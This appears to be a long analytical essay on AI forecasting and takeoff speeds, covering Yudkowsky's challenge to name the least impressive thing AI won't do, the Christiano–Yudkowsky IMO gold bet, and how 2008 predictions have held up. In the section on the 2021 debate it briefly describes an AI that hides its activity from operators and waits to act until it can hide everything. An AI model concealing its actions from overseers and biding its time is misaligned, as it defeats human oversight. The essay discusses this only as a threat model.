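The essay also gives historical examples of people misjudging how close they were to a breakthrough. According to Yudkowsky, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that people say "fifty years" when they don't see how to do something, and that not seeing how feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. If the inventors couldn't tell, researchers further from the leading project have even less chance.

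*Failures in technology forecasting?* (Aird, 2020) re-examines these cases, which the philosopher Toby Ord had also used in *The Precipice*. Fermi had called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when asked what that meant, said ten percent. Things with a ten percent chance do happen one time in ten, so Fermi may have been well calibrated. Wright's remark comes from a speech he gave in 1908, when he was already famous for flying. He may have embellished the story, misremembered it, or been recalling a moment of frustration that was never a real forecast.

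Aird's more important objection is about how the cases were chosen. People who look for experts' blunders will find four good examples whether experts are right 99% of the time or 1% of the time, so finding them is almost no evidence of how often experts are right.

Some readers thought Aird was too critical of the anecdotes. One said that every fact had checked out and that Aird had offered only speculation against the usual reading of Wright and Fermi. Another agreed that the ten percent figure changed the story, but argued that it hardly helps anyone who has to rely on experts. If an expert privately thinks there is a ten percent chance of something enormous and publicly calls it remote, listeners will get the wrong idea.

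Aird largely agreed with Yudkowsky's conclusions and objected only to the strength of this evidence. His objection seems right. The anecdotes refute the claim that experts would surely know if a breakthrough were two years away, but they don't show how often experts get this wrong. Anecdotes also tend to become neater as people repeat them. In the essay, Yudkowsky said he believed Fermi had also remarked that nuclear power was fifty years off, if it was possible at all, but that he had lost the citation. In a 2018 interview with the podcaster Sam Harris, which MIRI published, he repeated the remark without that caveat.

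### What happened to the two answers

The Winograd prediction held for its two years, but not for long afterward. The October 2017 essay doesn't date the panel, but it says the prediction had a year left to run. The recent score the panelist mentioned also fits the 58% that won a Winograd contest in 2016. That puts the deadline between late 2018 and early 2019.

Yudkowsky said an unexpected big breakthrough came a few months after the panel. He wasn't sure which paper he had read about, but a colleague found one from the right period that reported a score of up to 70%. That score was probably on a different or narrower set of questions, because *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) says the first system to beat chance on the original 285 sentences scored only 57.1%, in 2018.

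Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, give the later dates:

| Date | Best score | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 58% | 60 similar pronoun problems, at the contest |
| May 2019 | 72.5% | 273 of the original sentences |
| June 2019 | 89.0% | WNLI, the puzzles in another format |
| November 2019 | 90.1% | 273 of the original sentences |

The panelist was therefore right by some margin, but four to eight months after the deadline a program had scored above 80% on one version of the test. The same prediction extended to five years would have been badly wrong. This fits Yudkowsky's view that even experts can't foresee much beyond a year or two.

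The panelist was also wise to rule out success by any technique. The programs that reached 90% had learned from huge amounts of text and then trained on similar puzzles, and Kocijan and colleagues conclude that solving the puzzles was not a sign of common sense. Some could be solved by word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A program can choose the roof because "roof" and "repaired" often appear together. Other researchers found shortcuts like this in 37 of the 273 sentences. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned in 2011 that the challenge would inspire clever tricks and no real understanding.

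Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. People misjudge how hard tasks are for machines, and the impressive tasks that AI does first will tend to be those whose difficulty they misjudged most. We therefore learned a good deal about chess from Deep Blue's victory, and less about progress toward AGI. Likewise, a prediction that AI will fail at a task can turn out wrong without AI having become much more generally capable.

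The dishwasher prediction has lasted much longer, at least if it means a robot that can do the job dependably in an ordinary home. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reported in August 2026 that Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company, had begun renting out humanoid cleaners at $30 an hour, in a pilot open to 1,000 households. But a reporter who hired the robots explains in MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) that people at Tau's headquarters operate them remotely. Tau keeps the price low because it wants data on handling household objects, which robots are still learning to do. Language models could learn from the internet, but no comparable record exists of how to grip a cup.

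One of Tau's founders says its robot can already vacuum and mop without help, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a test by MIT Technology Review. To make beds and fold laundry, the robot still copies the motions of a human pilot. Even with a pilot, a robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

Demonstrations are further ahead. *Робот Unitree G1 научился убирать вещи, загружать посудомойку* (Jin, 2026) reported in July that the Chinese company Unitree's G1 humanoid robot had learned to tidy up and load a dishwasher. ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) describes a robot whose maker says it can load washing machines, fold towels and chop vegetables. A company could probably satisfy the panelist's literal words by now with one well-prepared demonstration, although loading a dishwasher isn't the same as putting clean dishes away in the right cupboards. The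 panelist didn't specify whose kitchen the robot would work in, or how many loads it would have to handle without breaking anything.

On the stricter reading, both answers were correct for the two years they covered. That counts slightly against the claim that the panelists had no model, but two successes are very little evidence. Both answers would hold 81% of the time if such claims came true 90% of the time, and still 36% of the time if they came true only 60% of the time.

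### Does silence mean that there was no model?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who agreed with most of the essay, replied the same month that it treated the panelists unfairly. He asked readers to imagine a researcher with a perfectly detailed model of future AI. This researcher could calculate the chance that a robot will put away dishes within two years, and might answer 3.74%. Finding the least impressive impossible thing is much harder, because the researcher has to search through all possible tasks and decide what "impressive" and "very confident" mean. People would have an answer ready only if they expected the question, and Mowshowitz thought hardly anyone ever asks it. He considered it a good sign that a room of experts stopped to think and then gave honest, tentative replies.

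This seems to me a sound objection to demanding immediate answers. A person can be sure that a ten-year-old won't be two meters tall by next summer without being able to name, on the spot, the smallest height the child won't reach. But even without finding the exact limit, the panelists could have named a task well beyond it, such as writing a good novel, and explained that they weren't sure about anything easier.

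Mowshowitz thinks they didn't because they had little to gain. A very safe answer would have looked absurdly cautious, and a bolder one might have been proved wrong and made its author a laughingstock. Yudkowsky mentions another reason for caution. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the room, and the panelists knew that if they named something too easy, he would have DeepMind do it.

That remark is partly a joke, but it has a precedent. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine". Aird notes that this annoyed Leo Szilard so much that he looked for a way to do it and thought of the chain reaction. So a panelist could have had a good model and still kept quiet, because naming a task would make someone more likely to do it.

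Still, fear of Hassabis only makes sense if the panelists thought a determined lab might manage the task in two years. In that case they weren't very confident it was impossible, and silence was the honest response. Social caution can explain why nobody named a borderline task, but it also suggests the panelists thought many tasks were borderline.

The silence is therefore weak evidence either way, since people with no model would have gone quiet and so would many people with a good one. Asking in private and giving people time would be more informative. One commenter on the essay, who helped run surveys of machine learning researchers, suggested asking those researchers. Researchers had already given dates for particular tasks in a survey by Grace and colleagues. As a group, they expected AI to outperform people at translation by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026. But those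 are forecasts of what AI will do, which a person can make without being confident about what it won't do.

Mowshowitz also doubted that a long-range forecast has to be based on short-range ones. A person might think that AGI needs several major insights that machine learning won't supply, or that research problems will become exponentially harder. Neither belief implies much about what AI will do in the next two years. He had once learned a great deal from watching two well-informed people argue carefully about when AGI would arrive, though neither made any concrete short-term predictions. Another reader compared AGI to the climate, whose long-term trends scientists can predict without knowing next month's weather.

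One example of such a person is a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay who worked on applications of machine learning, thought AGI was probably further away than Yudkowsky did, and admitted to giving inconsistent dates when pressed. The commenter's reasons were that AI was getting better at most tasks only as fast as computing power grew, and that it was very poor at applying what it had learned on one problem to another. The commenter was also confident that nobody would build AGI within five to ten years using only ideas published by 2017. These reasons might be wrong, but they show that the commenter had thought about the subject, even though nobody could use them to predict which household chore a robot would fail at in 2019.

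A reader of Mowshowitz's reply was suspicious of any model in which impressive new results never bring AGI closer. Such a model is compatible with almost any short-run outcome, so it is hard to see what could disprove it. The comparison with climate has a similar weakness. Climate scientists have long records and well-tested physics to explain why averages are easier to predict than storms, but nobody on the panel had anything comparable for AGI.

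Yudkowsky's question therefore works best against people who are confident because today's systems are clumsy and hard to build. That impression could change within two years, so they should be able to say which failures they expect to last that long. The question works less well against someone who can name an ingredient that AI lacks. A better question for that person is why the ingredient is necessary and why nobody will find it soon.

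## Can a one-year prediction test a belief about foom?

A foom skeptic, given time to think, might name a clear task and predict that AI won't do it within a year. The outcome is evidence for or against foom only if the two sides expected different things from that year, and often they didn't. Most people who found foom plausible expected any given year to be fairly ordinary. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he and Christiano would both forecast the near future by extending straight lines.

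People who expect foom and people who doubt it now differ more in their one-year predictions than they used to. Christiano recently forecast about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If a year passes at full speed without superintelligence, that favors the view of a skeptic who had ruled it out over Christiano's forecast by a factor of 1.5. But the result would mostly be evidence against the date, and much weaker evidence about how fast things will move once AI automates its own research.

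### How much one result is worth

The standard way to weigh a result is the likelihood ratio, which is the result's probability on one view divided by its probability on another. Suppose a skeptic gives a task a 95% chance of staying undone for a year, and a foom believer gives it 90%. If the task stays undone, the ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06 in the skeptic's favor. A listener who initially thought the two were equally likely to be right should now favor the skeptic by about 51 to 49.

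Twelve such results, if independent, multiply to about 1.9, which would move the same listener to 66%. After a year of correct monthly predictions, the listener would still have about a one in three chance of backing the wrong side.

If AI does the task, the ratio is 0.10/0.05, or 2 in the believer's favor. One success therefore cancels nearly thirteen failures, which is fair to the skeptic because both sides expect successes to be rare. But evidence builds up slowly whoever is right. On average, it would take roughly 150 to 180 of these questions to reach odds of 20 to 1.

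Real predictions are even weaker evidence, because they aren't independent. One new model that could use a computer reliably might do five of the twelve tasks. The challenge also asks skeptics for something they are very sure of, and believers may be just as sure. If both sides give a task a 98% chance of staying undone, the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever happens. If the skeptic says 99% and the believer says 90%, the skeptic gains a factor of 1.1 by being right and loses a factor of 10 by being wrong. A skeptic may decline the challenge simply because of this imbalance.

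### Fast progress and sudden progress

A success may not favor foom over fast but gradual progress. Many people expect AI to improve quickly but gradually, and they might also have given the task a 10% chance of being done. A listener might start with 50% on slow progress, 40% on fast but gradual progress and 10% on foom. After AI does the task, those become 33%, 53% and 13%. Most of the probability that slow progress loses goes to fast but gradual progress, and the odds between that view and foom stay at 4 to 1.

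A prediction that AI will still fail at a task can be wrong without any jump in ability. If a program scores 50, 60 and 70 on a test in successive years, someone who predicted it would stay below 65 is wrong in the third year, even though it gained 10 points each year. A list of tasks that AI has done also doesn't show that AI's contribution to research is speeding up further gains.

People also disagree about which trend to use. One critic of Christiano's approach accepted that the Go-playing strength of DeepMind's programs might look continuous on a graph drawn inside the company, but said that everyone outside saw a program suddenly beat one of the best players in the world. The critic complained that someone can always find, after the fact, a measure, a group and a range of years for which progress looks smooth. Yudkowsky said much the same, and expected that people would also be able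 to point to a smooth curve when the world ended.

Christiano had a good answer to this. If many plausible measures exist in advance, and a gradualist gives each one a higher chance of staying smooth than Yudkowsky does, then they disagree about many things that will happen soon and should be able to pick some to bet on.

### The search for a bet in 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's 2018 essay about takeoff speeds, and the two then debated it in a chat. They disagreed most about the systems that would come just before extremely powerful AI. Christiano expected a slightly worse AI to come first and to bring almost as much growth and military power, so he thought the world would already be in upheaval when the most powerful systems arrived.

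Yudkowsky objected, using the Chicago reactor as an illustration, that having most of a technology can produce almost none of its effect. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery, but they haven't got even a tenth of the way to the Moon. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to wait, but it might act once it could hide everything. In his view, a small technical step could therefore cause an enormous change in behavior.

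Christiano argued in his essay that evolution didn't select for chimpanzees to be useful across many fields, so usefulness could leap when something else improved slightly. Companies are trying to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that this is a reason AI might turn out differently but doesn't show that it will, and that human evolution did show that a fairly small change in design can open up many fields at once. He seems right that such leaps are possible, though the chimpanzee case gives little evidence of how common they are when thousands of engineers are looking for every smaller gain on the way, and Christiano seems right about that.

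None of this helps much in predicting what would happen in 2022. Christiano offered to bet on "literally anything at all" and listed areas where he expected Yudkowsky to do worse, such as how often measurable trends would break, where AI profits would come from, and how big DeepMind's lead was. He thought it was then Yudkowsky's turn, but Yudkowsky wanted him to write up his view of the next five years first, so that Yudkowsky could say where he disagreed.

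When Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed particular products, they found that they cared about different quantities. Christiano guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and would grow at closer to twofold than tenfold a year. He would have been surprised if romantic chatbots passed $1 billion in yearly revenue before self-driving cars passed $10 billion. Yudkowsky's impression was that the chatbots would reach $1 billion before cars could drive themselves freely. But he was mainly interested in whether AI would suddenly gain new abilities, and he wasn't sure that this would show up as profit. Christiano could accept a product going from nothing to $1 billion a year after someone had been spending $1 billion a year on it, but he thought the idea of spending $1 billion and then earning $100 billion a year was crazy.

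In his February 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano says he and Yudkowsky also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that Christiano could make surprising predictions of his own. They found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". Yudkowsky commented that he had named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a $10 trillion training run, average programmers earning $10 million a year, and a world economy that doubles in four years before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect the first two either, at least not before the most dangerous period was over. He was happy to bet on growth, but it was hard to see how Yudkowsky could win that bet before 2045 unless the world was ending, in which case he would have little use for the winnings.

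Christiano thought the difficulty revealed an asymmetry between his position and Yudkowsky's. He claimed that his own beliefs about AGI came from a general understanding of technology, which should also help him forecast ordinary events. But if Yudkowsky's beliefs about AGI had no bearing on ordinary events, he argued, then ordinary events couldn't support them. A commenter who also expected a hard takeoff more or less accepted this. On the commenter's view, AI advances come one after another, and AGI will be another advance with no necessary connection to the earlier ones.

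That position is consistent, but if short-run results can't count against a belief in foom, they can't count for it either, and Yudkowsky did want some credit. He said that AlphaGo and GPT-3 had caught people who reason like Hanson unprepared. This annoyed Christiano, who said that in 2013 he had extended a trend and expected AI to beat the best Go players within a few years. He also said he had privately given at least a 25% chance to language models scaling as well as they did. He admitted that outsiders had no reason to be convinced by forecasts he hadn't published, and the same is true of Yudkowsky's unpublished forecasts.

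### Fifty tasks instead of one

In May 2022 the commenter who had called AGI another damned thing suggested a better test, in which people would forecast how well AI will do on each of about 50 tasks over the next five years. Yudkowsky thinks AI progress is hard to predict, so he should expect everyone to forecast badly. He should also expect more sudden jumps than Christiano, who should expect better forecasts.

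Forecasts for 50 tasks would address the actual disagreement more directly than a single prediction about what AI can't do. For each task, forecasters could give a range that they think has an 80% chance of containing the result. If progress is as predictable as Christiano thought, about 40 of the 50 results should fall inside their ranges. If many more than 10 fall outside, on both sides, then AI is less predictable than the forecasters believed. If nearly all the results fall above the ranges, the forecasters underestimated the speed of progress. Checking how much of each five-year gain came in a single year would also help distinguish fast progress from sudden progress.

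The portfolio has the same weakness as a dozen yearly predictions, since one advance can affect many of the tasks. It also couldn't rule out foom. Fifty smooth curves would count against Yudkowsky's general picture of AI progress, but he could still say, with less reason, that AGI will be the exception.

### The Olympiad bet

The one bet they did find was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students attempt six problems, worth seven points each, over two days. A gold medal usually takes four or five complete solutions. They bet on whether an AI built before the contest could earn gold under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025.

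Christiano, who had been at the Olympiad in 2008, first thought that 2025 was completely out of reach. That same week, he looked up the problems and medal thresholds and raised his estimate to 8% for gold and 4% for solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky, who spent less time on the question, said at least 16% for gold. Christiano first recorded the two estimates for gold as under 8% and over 16%, then treated them as 8% and 16% after emailing Yudkowsky.

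The stake was intellectual credit, which Christiano measured in bits, with one bit for a factor of two. If an AI won gold, the ratio of their probabilities would be 16/8, so Yudkowsky would get one bit. If none did, the ratio would be 92/84, or about 1.1, and Christiano would get an eighth of a bit. These ratios are nearly the same as in the imaginary example above, even though the two had argued for months and were trying hard to disagree.

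Christiano wrote down in advance how the result would change his mind. A gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He would make a smaller change in the same direction if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. A silver or bronze wouldn't change his estimates. He warned that the bet was mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Theorem proving had attracted little investment and had no real trend to extend, so the result would be only weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded, profitable areas.

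Readers argued about the terms. One, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, pointed out that the problems in some years suit a specialized program. In 2015, such a program might have scored 35 points while being nowhere near able to solve the hardest problem. Another thought that doubling Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's was far too strong, because neither had thought much about the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the suggested doubling to a footnote.

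In 2024 a Google system scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal, though it took longer than the contest allows. Before the 2025 contest, the chance of success stood at 45% on the bet's page on the prediction market Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Christiano wrote there that the AI had to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours, that only complete solutions would count, and that a company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best one. He would accept the company's own grading if it looked defensible.

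In July 2025, OpenAI and Google announced IMO gold medals. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reports that each company's model solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, scoring 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. The market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result, which gave Yudkowsky his one bit of credit.

Mowshowitz didn't think the outcome was entirely clear-cut, because much of Christiano's doubt had been about the hardest problem. By Christiano's rule, that was problem 6, which both models failed, so his 4% prediction held. It would have failed soon after the deadline, when AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad.

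Shortly before the contest, Christiano wrote that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, and that he thought he had made the common mistake of overestimating how hard the tasks in his own field are for machines. Yudkowsky had also chosen the topic on which they disagreed most, which made Christiano's estimate more likely to be a bad one. The same problem affects the "least impressive" challenge. Someone who searches a skeptic's opinions for the most doubtful one will often find a mistake, but it won't be typical of the rest.

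Yudkowsky had made only modest claims for the bet in advance. He expected it to be very hard to find anything that he gave a 75% chance of happening within five years and Christiano gave 25%, and he wanted to "get up to a nice crawl" before attempting anything more dramatic. By the time the result came in, one reader said they had lost track of what the underlying disagreement was.

### Was the gold medal a jump?

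The medal is good evidence that AI was improving faster than Christiano had expected. It is less clearly evidence of sudden progress, even though he had promised that it would move him some way toward believing in a hard takeoff.

In *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the Olympiad problems with what AI could already do. A coach of the US team rated the difficulty of the five problems that the models solved between 5 and 25, and the sixth at 50. Two months before the Olympiad, Google had announced that one of its models had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national contest, and its 2024 silver-medal system had solved one rated 40. So the five solutions required no new ability, and the sixth problem was too hard to reveal a moderate improvement. Epoch AI did credit the models with being more reliable, because they had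 only one submission and made no logical errors in the five proofs.

Forecasts had also been shifting for years. Mowshowitz quotes a record of the median date at which forecasters expected an AI gold medal. It moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later, which was the largest revision and came three years before the medal. The median was 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024.

Some evidence points the other way. The 2024 system was built for mathematics, while OpenAI's was a general language model that worked in ordinary prose, without tools. Noam Brown, one of the researchers, said that the techniques were new and that the result surprised even many people at OpenAI. Mowshowitz thought this mattered much more than the medal, since a general method might bring large gains elsewhere. The result was a surprise, and it may well have been a real jump in what general models could do.

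But two companies made the jump at once. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that Google's model got the same score as OpenAI's and solved the same five problems. Harmonic, a smaller company, also solved those five, with a system that writes formal proofs. Brown said Google's approach was a bit different from his team's, and took this to mean that many research directions were promising. In 2008, Yudkowsky pictured one project pulling far ahead after an insight that the others lacked. The three-way tie, which nobody had bet on, is modest evidence against that picture.

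### How the 2008 expectations have held up

A longer record should be a better test than a single year. In 2023, a LessWrong user searched the book of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate for predictions that fifteen years of evidence could help judge. The user kept to one book to avoid cherry-picking, and asked for each question whether Hanson's or Yudkowsky's readers would have been more surprised by what happened.

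| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, AI or computer copies of scanned human brains? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Will AI systems be able to share what they have learned? | Only with great difficulty | Yes, as designs become standard | Hanson |
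| Will an improvement to one AI also help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| What matters most for progress? | Better algorithms | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Hanson |
| Will AI need what people have already learned? | Not much | Yes | Unclear |
| Will progress come from a few deep insights? | Yes | No, from many small ones | Unclear |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done a little better, though a reader who weighted the questions differently might call it a draw or a clear win for Hanson. Yudkowsky thinks he himself did better, and at least one commenter who reread the debate agreed.

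The question about computing power matters most for foom. In 2008 Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a mind as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer of the time, or maybe even on one from 1996. If so, an AI in a basement could become superhuman without buying or stealing any hardware. Over the next decade, the computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every six months, and nearly every advance depended on it. Anyone who had believed Yudkowsky would have found this very surprising.

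Yudkowsky's defenders replied that researchers in 2008 might eventually have invented today's methods if they had been given modern chips, but might also have got quite far on their own computers if they had been given today's research papers instead. A commenter also pointed out that a trained language model can run on a laptop, even though training it takes a data center. But the models that fit on a laptop in 2023 were far weaker than the best ones, and they couldn't go on learning there. Yudkowsky may still be right about what is possible in principle, but his view did badly as a forecast of how people would build AI.

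The verdicts on sharing are less certain. The reviewer noted that nearly all AI now uses similar neural networks, so an improvement to the standard design helps with speech, images and text alike. One commenter would still have sided with Yudkowsky on shared learning, because companies mostly retrain their systems from scratch and throw the old ones away. Others answered that researchers can merge the knowledge of two networks by averaging their internal numbers, though this generally works only if the networks started out the same. Hanson's case is stronger for methods, which a runaway project would have to keep to itself, than for learned knowledge.

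Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree about how much AI depends on accumulated human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program, learned Go without studying any human games and became better than its predecessors. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that centuries of accumulated skill counted for little. Hanson called it very small evidence, since he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly. Language models are far more general, and they learn from a large share of everything people have written. That seems to fit Hanson's view better, at least while the most capable AI keeps learning that way.

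Some readers thought the reviewer had been too kind to Hanson. Hanson's admiration for Cyc suggests he expected intelligence to need a lot of separate engineering for each skill, which is hard to reconcile with a single general network that writes, translates and programs. Yudkowsky has made the same argument, and has said he told Hanson at the time that one design could cover many fields. The reviewer searched the book for the example Yudkowsky remembered using, that people have no special part of the brain for designing cars, but couldn't find it. The search turned up related remarks about how broad a human-level AI's abilities would be, but none that clearly predicted a simple design would be enough.

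## Why are these predictions hard to choose and to word?

Like the search that led to the Olympiad bet, the "least impressive" challenge tends to pick out a mistaken estimate, but in the challenge the skeptics do the searching themselves.

Let I(t) be how impressive it would be if AI did task t by the deadline, and let q(t) be the chance that the skeptic gives AI of doing it. A skeptic who wants to be 95% sure has to solve this problem:

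minimize I(t) over all tasks t with q(t) ≤ 5%

The skeptic doesn't know p(t), the real chance that AI will do a task, so a task can get onto the skeptic's list either because AI is very unlikely to do it or because the skeptic has underestimated AI. The skeptic then has to pick from the least impressive end of the list, where underestimates are probably most common. We can doubt that AI will cure Alzheimer's disease within a year both because it hasn't done so yet and because people find the problem extremely hard. Only the first reason applies to folding a fitted sheet.

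Suppose a skeptic is 95% sure, for each of 100 tasks, that AI will fail at it. The real chance that AI succeeds is 2% for 90 of the tasks and 32% for the other ten. On average, AI will do 1.8 of the 90 and 3.2 of the ten, for a total of five out of 100, so the skeptic's ratings are right on average. But if those ten also look the least impressive, the skeptic will name one of them and be wrong 32% of the time. If the chance of naming one of the ten is only 50%, the skeptic will still be wrong 17% of the time, more than three times the claimed 5%.

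Bidders at auctions have a similar problem, which economists call the winner's curse. Their guesses about an item's value may be right on average, but the winner is usually someone who guessed too high.

When AI does the one task a skeptic named, we therefore learn less about the skeptic's other opinions than we might think. It would be fairer to ask for the skeptic's whole list of tasks, or to draw one from it at random. A skeptic who can name only one can choose a task well above the least impressive candidate, or claim less than 95% confidence. But the effect doesn't excuse being wrong year after year, because someone who has lost twice should know to name a more impressive task.

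Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher who in 2023 put the median date for AGI at around 2075, has described giving in to this pressure. When asked to be more specific in the comments on *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Benson-Tilsen named three things that AI wouldn't do soon. One was to match current language models after training on 300 times less data. Benson-Tilsen later explained that the first guess had been more like 1,000 or 10,000 times less. Benson-Tilsen lowered it because people usually ask for the least impressive thing, and still felt "somewhat confident-ish" at 300.

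### Morse code

The blogger nostalgebraist argued in *gpt-4 prediction*, shortly before GPT-4 came out, that AI doesn't gain abilities in roughly the order that people find them difficult. If that's right, it is harder to find an unimpressive task that AI will still fail at. GPT-3 had to be larger to learn fairly simple arithmetic than to translate skillfully between many pairs of languages. When researchers tested models of different sizes on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, scores rose smoothly with size on some tasks but stayed at zero and then shot up on others. Even a large model could succeed or fail depending on irrelevant details of phrasing.

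GPT-3 couldn't understand Morse code, and nostalgebraist checked that the first version of ChatGPT couldn't either. When LessWrong users were naming things that GPT-4 would fail at, nostalgebraist was tempted to answer "Morse code". That seemed as safe a guess as any, and the task is unimpressive, since a person can decode Morse with only a table of dots and dashes.

But nostalgebraist expected models to learn Morse code at some size, and had no reason to think that this size was larger than GPT-4's except that smaller models had failed. The blogger concluded that the prediction would reveal nothing about its author or GPT-4, whether or not it came true, and didn't post it. That seems correct for a single guess with no theory behind it, though "nothing" is slightly too strong, since a person who got fifty such guesses right would have shown some skill.

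The blogger nostalgebraist predicted that GPT-4 wouldn't be very useful, and that for at least a year after its release, businesses would use it for about the same kinds of work as GPT-3, in about the same amounts. nostalgebraist deliberately left the prediction loose, but gave readers a way to check it by noting at the end of the post that OpenAI expected dramatic revenue growth and that the two forecasts almost certainly couldn't both be right.

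### What if the missing ability isn't a task?

Benson-Tilsen's main objection to the challenge is that nobody can express what AI lacks in the form of a task. Developers train AI on work that is quick, easy to score and well supplied with examples. Benson-Tilsen thinks the best signs of real understanding are slow, hard to score and rarely recorded, which also makes them hard to talk about. If a skeptic can describe a task precisely enough to bet on, a company can probably train AI on it. Skeptics could then answer the challenge only with the kinds of predictions that AI is about to prove wrong.

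Cotra, who expects much faster progress, noticed the same bias, so the objection is more than an excuse for skeptics. A footnote to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) says that Cotra chose the tasks in a list of forecasts for 2026 partly because they were easy to specify, and that this also makes them disproportionately easy for AI. A record of only well-specified tasks will tend to overstate AI's ability across all the work people do.

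On this view, AI lacks the ability to come up with ideas for itself. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate between Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who expects AGI much sooner, uses the example of a child learning about chairs. Children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is, and attach the word to the idea afterward. Adults do something similar whenever they pick up a knack or see a new way to think about a problem. But "having insights" is not a task anyone could put in a bet.

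When pressed for an answer, Benson-Tilsen says that AI won't "make lots of original interesting math concepts". Some object that this is too impressive, since it describes the height of intellectual work. Benson-Tilsen suspects that AI will also fail for decades at many things that far more people can do, but doesn't know how to describe those as tasks. Mathematics is the exception, because mathematicians are supposed to turn new ways of thinking into explicit definitions, and others can see when they haven't.

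Other people find the answer too vague. One commenter thought it depended heavily on what a person finds interesting, and Benson-Tilsen agreed that it was hard to pin down. More exact versions had problems too. When someone proposed that an AI solve a problem by introducing a new definition that people find useful, Benson-Tilsen pointed out that a short program could print thousands of definitions by combining known properties at random, and a few would probably be new and useful. Benson-Tilsen's own proposal was to remove every mention of angular momentum from an AI's training data and see whether the AI could still learn to answer questions about it. But physicists had studied angular momentum long before they had the cross product, the kind of multiplication that textbooks now use to define it, so it was unclear whether the cross product should be removed too. Benson-Tilsen eventually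 called the example underspecified and confused.

There may even have been an early counterexample. *Bad at Arithmetic, Promising at Math*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous cohenmacaulay, describes a concept that GPT-3 came up with, called an n-cohesive ring. A ring is a number system with addition, subtraction and multiplication, such as arithmetic on a clock. On a four-hour clock, 3 × 3 makes 9, which is the same as 1. A clock is 1-cohesive if every prime factor of its number of hours divides the count of numbers on it that can be multiplied by something to give 1. A four-hour clock has two such numbers, 1 and 3, and the only prime factor of 4 is 2, which divides two, so the clock is 1-cohesive. A six-hour clock also has two, 1 and 5, but 6 has the prime factor 3, which doesn't divide two, so it isn't 1-cohesive. For larger n, the nth power of each prime factor has to divide the count.

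According to the post, a strong theorem about the concept could appear in a mid-tier journal, though there was some human "handholding and cherrypicking". Almost three years later, someone remarked that the example was probably a fluke if there was still no better one. In any case, a single concept wouldn't refute a prediction about "lots" of them.

The AI proofs of 2026 are harder to dismiss. After an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the number theorist Arul Shankar said AI can have "original ingenious ideas", Physics World reported. In August, James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that a problem about the distribution of primes had needed a real new idea, and that Claude seemed to have supplied one.

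But proving a theorem is a different task from inventing a concept that other mathematicians go on to use. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, also from August, says that AI recombines existing ideas in new ways and has not yet developed conceptually new theories, but warns that this may soon change. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, goes further and calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work, and human understanding its real product. Benson-Tilsen had also allowed that AI would do very impressive things on problems that mostly require manipulating concepts people already have.

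The proofs therefore count against the idea that AI has almost no mathematical creativity, but they don't refute Benson-Tilsen's answer. To refute it, mathematicians would have to take many concepts from AI's work and build on them. Even if the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November contains some such concepts, it could take years to see whether that happens. Benson-Tilsen has said that mathematicians building on AI's concepts in this way would be surprising and alarming, but might be less of a step toward general intelligence than it sounds. This weakens the prediction, because it could turn out false without changing its author's mind.

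A spectator at a live debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski gave another reason not to rely on limits named one at a time. An optimist can think of a fix for each shortcoming a skeptic names, but after enough rounds the optimist should expect others that nobody has named yet. Demski compared AI research to a game of whack-a-mole with unlimited retries, in which developers can keep fixing shortcomings as they appear. He also thought AI could greatly speed up research while some shortcomings remained. A skeptic could lose every round of the challenge and still be right that AI lacks something important, but other people would have little reason to believe it.

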